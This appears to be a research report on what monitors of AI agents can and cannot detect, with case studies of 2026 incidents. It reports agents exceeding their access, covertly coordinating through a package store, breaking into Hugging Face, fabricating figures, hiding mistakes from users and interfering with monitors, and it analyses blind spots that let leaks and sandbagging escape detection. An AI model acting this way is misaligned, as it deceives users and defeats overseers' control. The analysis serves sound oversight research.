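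A monitor cannot enforce even some safety properties by stopping the agent. If the agent has a 30-day deadline, the monitor can report on day 31 that the agent missed it, but stopping the agent earlier would not have prevented this, since time would have passed anyway.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this kind of analysis to a gate that allows or blocks each of an agent's tool calls before it takes effect. The gate can enforce a daily cap on transfers to each recipient by keeping running totals. It can't enforce a rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation, because it can't retract a payment that has gone out, and blocking the payment would disrupt runs in which the agent was going to confirm. A system that could hold the payment and release it with the confirmation could enforce the rule.

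A rule can be a safety property and still be hard to enforce. Ray gives the example of a ban on emailing personal information to unapproved recipients. The gate can look up the recipient, but it needs a judge to decide whether the text contains personal information, and the judge will sometimes be wrong.

Many of the detectors described earlier read traces after the run and raise alerts but don't block actions, so Schneider's limit on enforcement does not apply to them directly. They can detect that a finished run contains no confirmation, much as AgentSpy scores obligations at the end of a run. But some duties may remain open after the run ends. If the invoice agent sets an invoice aside because its purchase order is missing, the agent may pay it in another run a week later, and the first trace can't show whether that will happen.

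### Why a leak may not appear in any one trace

Some rules concern how runs relate to each other. Clarkson and Schneider call a rule about a set of runs a hyperproperty, and secrecy is their main example.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of it for agents. A user asks a scheduling assistant to find a time for a team meeting and allows it to share which slots are free, but not why the others are busy. The same slots are free in two runs. In the first, one of the busy slots holds an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In the second, that busy slot holds a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Either offer is acceptable on its own, but if the assistant always chooses this way, a colleague who knows the pattern can infer from an offer of slot 11 that the user has an interview.

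The rule that the assistant breaks applies to every pair of runs *a* and *b*:

if request(*a*) = request(*b*) and free(*a*) = free(*b*), then offer(*a*) = offer(*b*)

This rule compares offers across runs, so a single run can't break it. A monitor that reads one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will therefore never detect this kind of leak, however capable it is. The monitor could block every offer the assistant makes after reading the reasons, but that would also block harmless offers.

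Pandey and colleagues tested this on nine language models, running each of ten versions of the scenario three times. When the models judged the steps of one run at a time, eight never blocked anything. The ninth, Kimi K2.6, blocked a step in 3 of the 30 trials, compared with 1 of 30 in a harmless control. When the same models saw both runs together, eight flagged the leak in all 30 trials and Llama 4 Maverick flagged it in 17. None of the six published guard designs the researchers surveyed compares runs.

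The proof concerns what a monitor would miss, and doesn't show that agents often leak in this way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't leak this way in any of 80 trials. Agents' behaviour also varies by chance, so a defender has to compare many runs, because a different offer in a second run may be due to chance alone.

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) proves that the number of runs needed to tell two patterns of behaviour apart grows with 1/*ε*², where *ε* is the difference between them. Halving the difference therefore quadruples the number of runs needed.

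Xu also treats less extreme cases, in which a leak leaves some sign in the trace. Let TV be the total variation distance between leaking and clean traces, which is 0 if both kinds of run produce the same traces equally often and 1 if they never produce the same trace. For a monitor that reads one trace,

best balanced accuracy = ½ + ½ TV

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of leaks the monitor blocks and the share of clean runs it approves. At a total variation distance (TV) of 0.2, no monitor can exceed 60% balanced accuracy.

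In Xu's tests, an assistant sometimes answered a customer with another customer's data. If it gave somebody else's plausible address, the monitor could not detect the error. If it gave a blood group instead of an address, a 20-line program caught every case, but nine language models averaged only 60.9%. When seven of those models were told to check whether the answer was the right kind of value, their average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. Many misses are therefore due to the monitor rather than a theoretical limit.

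Xu looked for leaks that a single trace cannot reveal by running the request again with the other customer's data changed. Models given both answers and a rule for comparing them averaged 90.0%, while models told to imagine the second answer stayed at chance. However, the defender has to decide what to compare. Comparing only the requested value caught 99.7% of leaks in that value but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the answer. Comparing everything caught 90.4% of those other leaks but also flagged 75.7% of clean answers. Rerunning an invoice agent would also require a test copy of the company's systems.

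Preventing a leak may be easier than detecting one. Pandey and colleagues suggest producing each answer only from information the agent is allowed to reveal. For example, a scheduling assistant can't leak why a slot is busy if it never sees the reason.

### Why the same actions can serve different purposes

Suppose an employee asks an agent to export last quarter's customer records to the employee's work folder, which the employee has permission to do. The employee may need the records for an audit or may intend to sell them. The request, the tool calls and the file are identical in both cases, so the TV between them is 0 and a monitor that reads only the trace can do no better than guess.

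*On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) studies this problem with a hospital example. A physician takes an X-ray and sends the patient's record to a private practice that the physician owns. Privacy rules allow this for treatment but not for profit. The auditor works out what a physician who cared only about treatment would do. In the model, the X-ray is enough for a diagnosis 90% of the time, and otherwise the practice's special test is needed. If the X-ray was enough and the physician sent the record anyway, the auditor can prove a violation. If the X-ray was unclear, sending the record is the best plan for both treatment and profit, so the auditor can't tell from the log which purpose the physician had.

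An auditor can therefore prove some violations, but Tschantz and colleagues consider it practically impossible to prove compliance. They add that this matters little if the physician still acts as a well-meaning one would. Their point is fair for the X-ray, since the patient gets a useful test, but less reassuring for the customer records, because the employee does the harm later, outside the agent's trace.

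Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove something more general. Even somebody who knows what an agent would do in every situation can't deduce its goals from that alone. Let *p* be a planner, meaning a way of turning a goal *R* into behaviour, and let −*p* be a planner that treats every goal as its opposite. Then

(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*)

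An agent that competently pursues a goal behaves exactly like one that pursues the opposite goal and always chooses the worst action for it. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the two are about equally simple. To infer the goal, an observer has to assume something about how rational the agent is. Defenders routinely assume that an employee who copies a database meant to copy it, which is usually sensible. But this assumption doesn't distinguish an auditor from a thief, because both are competent and mean to copy the database.

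### Whether context can reveal the purpose

A monitor could examine the assigned task, the recipient of the data and the agent's written reasoning as well as the tool calls.

Knowing the assigned task helps a monitor detect someone who lies about it. If the company keeps a list of audits, an export without a matching audit is suspicious. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) requires checking both whether the user may perform this action on these data for this purpose and whether the user can still achieve the purpose. A monitor making these checks would therefore need the permitted purposes and the workflow for each, as well as the log. An auditor who does the audit and also sells a copy of the data would still pass both checks.

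The recipient is a strong clue if the agent sends the data straight to a private account. But in the example, both employees save the file in the same work folder, so the monitor would need records of what happened to the file afterwards, perhaps from the employee's laptop or the company's mail gateway.

An agent's written reasoning can show why it acted. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that one agent in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face justified continuing by noting that its peers were doing the same. But the agent that exports the records doesn't know what the employee plans to do with them, so its reasoning would probably be about an audit in both cases.

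This context also has to be trustworthy. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) finds that rules that use context can make finer distinctions, but depend on parts of the trace that an attacker can write into. Neither the employee nor the agent can be allowed to edit the list of audits, or any other record used to check a trace.

The reply about context is therefore partly right. More records make it possible to distinguish many pairs of cases that look identical in the trace, but collecting them reduces privacy and adds administrative work. The argument about purpose still applies when the additional records are also identical.

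### Omissions and poor work

An omission leaves no entry in the trace, so a monitor can detect it only by comparing the trace with what the agent should have done. For invoices, a written procedure sets out the required steps. But if an agent is asked to look for anything odd in a supplier's accounts, checks three of them and stops, there is no such procedure to show whether it should have checked more.

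The agent's instructions can supply some of the expectations that a monitor lacks. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and checks traces against them. In 424 customer service traces, the tool found violations that scoring the outcome alone had missed. It can't detect a failure to do something that the instructions never mention.

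False reports can hide omissions too. In a pilot test on 30 problems, *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 used a tool to recheck its work in two traces and only claimed to have checked in three others. A monitor can establish that the model made no tool call, but not whether it checked its answer without one.

Poor work can be difficult to recognise even when the agent is trying its best. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) tested how well methods distinguish failed runs from successful ones after reading the whole trace. On 660 customer service runs, the AUROC ranged from 0.49, no better than guessing, to 0.67. On 376 software runs, the best method reached 0.85. A low score alone doesn't show whether the trace lacks the evidence or the method fails to use it.

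To detect deliberate underperformance, a monitor also needs evidence that the agent could have done better. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports that auditors found nothing suspicious in the transcripts of one model that had learned to imitate a weaker one. Xu compares deliberate underperformance to a leak, since both consist of a difference between two runs, but does not test the comparison. A defender would probably need results from the same agent on similar tasks under other conditions.

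### A new agent's first runs

A new agent has no history to depart from. Suppose a monitor flags any session in which the agent reads more records than in all its earlier ones. If the sessions are independent and the agent's habits don't change, each session is equally likely to be the largest, so after *n* harmless sessions the chance of a false alarm on the next is at most

1 / (*n* + 1)

After nine sessions, the lowest false-alarm rate the monitor can guarantee is 10%, and it needs 999 sessions to guarantee 0.1%. The agent may do damage long before then. A provisional baseline from test runs or similar agents helps, but only fixed rules, such as a €5,000 limit on payments, work fully from the first run.

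### Harm that no single agent does

Suppose forty invoice agents each pay €4,000 to the same new supplier. Every payment is below the limit, but together they come to €160,000. This could be fraud, or forty departments might have bought the same software. A monitor that adds up payments by recipient would at least show the total.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that most existing systems check individual actions, not whether the agent completed the whole task safely. In 22 of 60 test runs by Pandey and colleagues, an agent based on Qwen3-30B disclosed more of a user's calendar than the user had agreed to, through steps that were each acceptable on their own. With a guard that compared each step with the agent's purpose, this still happened in 20 runs. A guard that added up the disclosures over each run prevented all of these cases and blocked none of 120 harmless runs.

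An attacker can likewise divide harmful activity among many accounts, as Brown, Bhargav and colleagues point out in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026). In Clarkson and Schneider's abstract version, a system splits a secret into *k* shares and reveals one per run. Someone who sees fewer than *k* runs can't know that the system has revealed the whole secret.

A group of agents can also cause harm without an attacker. Anderson argues that such a group may lack the safety properties its members have, and cites the July 2026 message board as an example.

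### What a monitor can and cannot detect

The table below assumes a complete, accurate trace, an established baseline and no attempt at evasion. "Usually" refers to recall and doesn't mean that false alarms are rare.

| Detectable from behaviour? | What happens | Reason | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually | Unusual volume | The count is far outside the agent's past range | The task, to explain legitimate large jobs |
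| Usually | New resource or destination | It does not appear in the agent's history | A list of approved resources and recent changes |
| Usually | Broken workflow order | A step is missing or comes too early | A written procedure |
| Usually | Loop | The agent repeats a call far more often than normal | The tool's error messages |
| Sometimes | Wrong argument | Arguments vary in harmless runs, and a wrong one can look ordinary | A trusted record of the right value, such as the supplier's bank account |
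| Sometimes | Slow drift | Each session resembles the last, and an updated baseline moves with them | A fixed copy of a reviewed baseline and a log of approved changes |
| Not from behaviour alone | Permitted act with a wrong purpose | An honest run can produce the same trace | The task from a separate system, and records of what happened to the data later |
| Not from behaviour alone | Omission outside any known procedure, or deliberately poor work | The trace doesn't show what the agent should or could have done | A list of duties with deadlines, an independent check of the result, and comparable runs |
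| Not from behaviour alone | Leak within allowed output | The leak is a difference between runs that are each acceptable | Repeated runs in which only the secret changes |

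## What did monitoring catch and miss in the agent incidents of 2026?

OpenAI's staff or software detected parts of the agents' behaviour three times before the agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and once more afterwards. Hugging Face's tools detected the intrusion while it was happening. Monitoring can fail to prevent harm if it misses the behaviour, or if nobody works out what a warning means and acts in time.

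| Date | Signal | What followed | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | No reported action | Response |
| 27 June | Alert about a port sweep | Staff trace it to the agents and let the run continue | Response |
| 5 July | Alert after an outage | Staff find a compromise, repair it and resume evaluations on 7 July | Detection was late, interpretation incomplete |
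| 8–13 July | Heavy message traffic, but no reported alert at OpenAI | Agents reach the internet and attack Hugging Face | Detection |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face's software connects several warnings | The software pages nobody | Interpretation of severity, then response |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | OpenAI asks whether its own data are affected | Interpretation |
| 19 July | Alert about unusual identity-related calls | Staff start stopping runs that day and contain the agents on 20 July | Detection was late |

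### Three warnings before the intrusion

The agents worked in isolated containers and got their software from Artifactory, a package store on OpenAI's network. According to OpenAI, an agent first wrote its own file there on 20 April. On 12 May an agent left a note asking for a file it needed, and soon other agents were finding such notes and adding their own. By 26 May some agents were using the store to reach the internet.

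A team at OpenAI noticed the message board and the internet access around that time. OpenAI reports no action as a result, and says that in early July its incident response leaders still didn't know how significant the board was. The delay may have made the later attack more likely. The model that drove the attack was in training while the board and the internet access were available, and during one of its training runs the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply.

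On 26 June, agents taking the hacking test ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the package store. The next day a security tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program checks which network connections other machines will accept. Staff traced the sweep to the evaluation and found that the agents were using the store both as a message board and as a route into the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons, but hacking may have looked normal to them in a hacking test. A baseline for such a test has to distinguish attacks on the assigned target from attacks on anything else.

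The agents then used the store so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. The outage triggered an alert nine days after they had gained administrator rights. Agents that sent less traffic might not have caused an outage. Investigators found an unauthorised user account and other signs of a full compromise. They took the store offline, withdrew the agents' credentials, blocked the routes the agents had used and reported the flaw to the store's developer.

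These repairs addressed the weaknesses staff had found but not the agents' tendency to look for others. OpenAI brought a rebuilt store online early on 6 July and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, an agent reached the internet again. That afternoon another agent started a new message board, using folder names as messages.

### What a baseline could have shown

METR found that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files to the new board by the end of 13 July, roughly 13,000 a day. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI reports no alert of its own from this period.

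Agents were supposed to use the store to download packages. Thousands of new folders a day would be unusual, so counting folders could probably have revealed the board without any monitor reading the messages. But the count would need a clean history for comparison. Agents had been leaving notes since May, so a baseline built from June's traffic would have included some of that activity as normal.

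Building a baseline for each agent would also have been difficult. Until early July, many agents used the same credentials for the store, so its access records alone might not have shown which agent had written what. Salesforce's security team had run into a similar problem with logs that did not identify the agent. A baseline for the whole store would have avoided this problem but would not have identified the agents responsible.

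### How Hugging Face detected the intrusion

Hugging Face used a form of anomaly detection. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model separates likely threats from routine noise in the warnings from the company's security tools. Several of these warnings, taken together, revealed the intrusion.

Anzenna, a security vendor that quotes Hugging Face's later technical timeline, reports that the monitoring software correctly connected the warnings but failed to raise their priority, so it never alerted the staff on call. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Hack was Cheap Persistence at Work* gives the same explanation. However, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) says that the warnings were never connected during the attack. Hugging Face's own disclosure supports Anzenna and Recorded Future, because it says that connecting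 the warnings exposed the compromise.

Hugging Face has not said when the software made the connection, so it is unclear how much this delayed the response. The agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. noze gives their last action as 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut their network access. The missing page can therefore have delayed the response by at most about 58 hours. The training organisation SANS, drawing on a debriefing by Hugging Face, also says that the alerts came over a weekend and had the wrong severity. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July fell on weekends too. Agents keep working at weekends, so a response that depends on office hours gives them extra time.

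The agents' behaviour may help explain the low severity, because software that judged severity by the damage done would have had little to report. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered from the whole campaign failed. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that every destructive command the agents sent to cloud services was only a simulation, which shows what a command would do without carrying it out.

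Recorded Future recommends judging alerts together as events develop, instead of one at a time. A suspicious login on Friday might mean little alone, but it should count for more if the same account contacts an unfamiliar server on Saturday. This resembles adding up small departures from normal behaviour over many sessions, and it suits attacks that produce many weak signals. Recorded Future sells a product based on this idea, though it admits that nobody can guarantee the product would have prevented the intrusion.

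Anzenna argues that the agents' behaviour was easier to detect than the content of their traffic. For example, somebody outside Hugging Face was using credentials that belonged to its internal machines, and a rule can detect this without examining what the traffic contains. The agents had encoded their data, and an initial text search of the captured traffic found only about a quarter of the secrets they had taken. This supports behavioural analysis, but Anzenna chose its examples after the attack and doesn't report how often the same signs would occur in harmless work.

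Decoys are another possible remedy. A decoy credential has no legitimate use, so any attempt to use it is suspicious, and the defender needs no baseline of normal behaviour. SANS expects agents to fall for decoys more readily than careful people do, because agents try so many things so quickly. Hugging Face's team said it should have had decoys in place, though we can't tell from the incident whether they would have worked.

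AI helped more clearly after detection. Hugging Face used agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and says this took hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious warning pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

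### How OpenAI connected the two investigations

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, and that the system seemed to use software built for security research. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI's staff had found that agents in a hacking test had taken over the company's package store. The announcement was a strong clue that the two incidents were connected, though the connection is much easier to see in hindsight.

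The alert that led OpenAI to the answer came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when a security tool detected unusual calls, linked to the package store, to the systems that manage identities and access. Agents had first forged administrator credentials for the rebuilt store six days earlier, on 13 July. OpenAI's summary dates the first containment measures to 20 July, but its detailed timeline shows that staff began stopping the active evaluations at 17:37 on 19 July, about five and a half hours after the alert. During those hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and took control of a host computer.

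On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that its own investigation had already led it to replace two of the credentials. This was strong evidence that the companies were investigating the same attack.

Public accounts disagree about who discovered the attack. OpenAI wrote on 21 July that its own security team had found the activity. Martin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*, reports that OpenAI knew nothing of the hack until Hugging Face told it weeks later. The technical report supports part of each account. An internal alert started OpenAI's investigation, but OpenAI needed information from Hugging Face to link its agents to the intrusion. It made that link a week after the attack ended, so Martin's "weeks" is too long.

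Forlini argues that if OpenAI was fully unaware of what its agents were doing, this casts doubt on its ability to monitor them. The technical report gives a different reason for doubt. Some staff knew about the message board and the unauthorised internet access well before July, but the evaluations continued.

Stopping the agents completely also took time. OpenAI ended all training and use of the main model on 25 July, but found another version from the same family still running on 29 July. A company needs an up-to-date inventory of its agents to shut them down as well as to build their baselines.

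### Would reading the agents' reasoning have prevented it?

OpenAI says that the chain-of-thought monitoring it had deployed by August would have detected the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, so their reasoning contained plenty of evidence. The new board also appeared about 60 hours before internal data first left Hugging Face's servers, so there was time for a warning.

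The number of agents would have helped as well. More than 50 had joined the board within a few hours of the first message. If a monitor had only a 5% chance of flagging each one, and the chances were independent, it would flag at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

The chances of catching each agent would not be independent, because a monitor that misclassified one agent's reasoning might misclassify the others' in the same way. Still, a monitor with low recall for single agents can do well at detecting a large group.

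A test on a known incident is still weaker than a live one. OpenAI made its retrospective reviews better at finding this kind of behaviour after it knew what had happened. If the deployed monitor benefited from that knowledge, it had an advantage that no monitor had in July. The claim also lacks a false positive rate. A monitor that paged staff about every difficult evaluation would have caught this one too, but staff might have stopped paying attention to its alerts.

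Paging staff might not have stopped the attack either. On 27 June, staff received an alert, identified its cause correctly and let the agents continue. A live test would have to include the people who respond. OpenAI could fix the monitor's settings in advance, stage a harmless incident without warning the on-call staff, and measure how long they took to stop it. It could also count the false alarms that paged staff over several months of ordinary work.

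OpenAI ran another retrospective test with auto-review, a feature of its coding product that uses a second model to check actions needing special permission before the agent carries them out. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This may be slightly better evidence, because auto-review was built for ordinary customers and not for this incident. But the test again used only runs that OpenAI already knew were harmful, so it did not measure false alarms.

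### The monitor that covered other agents

OpenAI had been reading agents' reasoning well before the attack, but mainly in a different part of the company. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system the company made public in March. After a session with an internal coding agent ended, GPT-5.4 Thinking read the record, looked for actions that conflicted with the user's intent or the company's rules, and sent suspicious cases to people. AI News reports that the model assigned each session a severity within 30 minutes of its end.

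OpenAI reported that the monitoring system had examined tens of millions of traces, raising about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. It had also flagged every case that employees had reported themselves.

The number of alerts is very low. Even if all 1,000 moderate-severity alerts were false, the false positive rate at that severity across 20 million traces would be about 1 in 20,000 (0.005%), compared with 3% to 7% for most of the published detectors discussed earlier. Lower-severity alerts would add to the total, but staff could investigate 1,000 moderate ones.

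The monitor's recall is much harder to judge. If employees had reported ten cases, a monitor with a true recall of 74% would still flag all ten about one time in twenty. Employees also tend to report conspicuous behaviour, so the cases they report are probably easier to catch than average. If employees and the monitor miss the same subtle actions, comparing their reports won't show it.

The good results also applied only to the agents the system covered. According to the technical report, chain-of-thought monitoring had focused on internal coding, not on research work such as the ExploitGym evaluations. The July agents mostly escaped this monitoring because OpenAI had not applied it to them, not because they had evaded it. Reviewing sessions only after they ended would have been another weakness, since an agent that runs for two days can do a great deal before its first review.

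### What OpenAI changed in August

After the incident, OpenAI plans to monitor every workload in which a model has access to tools, including training and evaluation. The monitors check the available reasoning, the tool calls and longer sequences of activity for behaviour such as deception, data theft and attempts to get round safeguards.

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor identifies worrying activity. The most serious alerts page people at any hour. If those people can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds.

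Staff should now stop a run unless they can show that it's safe. On 27 June they seem to have presumed the opposite, letting the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule should reduce the risk that staff will again understand an alert but not act on it. It will also interrupt more legitimate research, though OpenAI's report doesn't include a false positive rate from which to estimate how much.

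If both steps took their full 30 minutes, staff would pause an agent an hour after the monitor identified the problem. That would have been fast enough to interrupt the Hugging Face attack, since more than 11 hours passed between the agents' first access to internal data and their first command on a Hugging Face server. But Anzenna reports that the agents used a single stolen credential to take control of two groups of machines within one second. No one can respond quickly enough to stop that, so permissions have to prevent it.

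The plan also extends monitoring beyond the agents' reasoning by adding decoys and the host sensors and network monitoring described earlier. These help partly because agents may interfere with a monitor, as two of OpenAI's coding agents did.

OpenAI now offers customers a related service, described in *Misalignment monitoring*, that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions while the agent works and can stop a conversation. OpenAI warns that the service can miss problems and flag legitimate activity, and advises customers to keep requiring human approval for important actions. That advice is sensible for the invoice agent, which could make a wrong payment before the review was complete.

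### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic disclosed four intrusions by its Claude models between 30 July and 9 September 2026. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI all disclosed incidents of this kind months after they happened. A late disclosure prevents outsiders from checking the company's response in the meantime, but it doesn't show when the company first noticed the problem.

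Anthropic's September assessment found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, so evasion doesn't explain why the attacks went as far as they did. The exercises were supposed to have no internet access, and any connection to an outside address broke their rules, so a monitor could have detected the problem without understanding the model's purpose. An independent check of the network could have stopped the first such connection.

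The assessment studied the models' behaviour in retrospect, so it is better evidence of why they acted as they did than of how well a live monitor would have performed.

### OpenAI's September disclosures

On 16 September, OpenAI published six further cases of misaligned behaviour along with a new procedure for reporting them. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates for several:

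| Discovered | What the model did |
|---|---|
| 25 May | Used an access key it had found online without permission, then invented the figures it could not obtain |
| 25 May | Uploaded its own file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source |
| 9 July | Put instructions in its summaries to hide mistakes from the user |
| 9 August | Added unrelated instructions to 27 task summaries |

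Some of these discoveries came long after the event. In one case, which The Indian Express dates to October 2025, a model uploaded a file so that it could cite it. This appears to be the case that OpenAI discovered on 25 May 2026. If so, it went unnoticed for about seven months. The two May cases were discovered on the same date, which also suggests a review of old records rather than live alerts. The dates alone don't show whether software or an employee found the cases.

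Some behaviour in these cases would be difficult to detect from tool calls. The model's actions may look ordinary even when a summary tells it to hide its mistakes, so a monitor has to read the summary. An upload to an unfamiliar website is easier to detect because the destination is new. In the citation case, the model had already found the right answer, so checking only the answer would have missed the problem.

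Outsiders brought other incidents to public attention. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on an old German wiki for software developers that had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. Comparing the posts with any baseline of the wiki's normal activity would have exposed them at once, but people are unlikely to monitor a site that nobody uses.

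OpenAI already knew about the episode. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that officials had chosen not to disclose it, and that OpenAI later said it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported. CNA also reports that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after third parties made them public.

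Under OpenAI's new procedure, employees can report possible incidents to the safety and alignment teams, which decide whether to investigate. OpenAI also plans to publish cases before it has fully fixed them, which should give outsiders more evidence about what monitors and employees notice. OpenAI cautions that the six cases are not a complete list and don't show how often misalignment occurs, so nobody can use them to calculate the share of incidents its monitoring catches.
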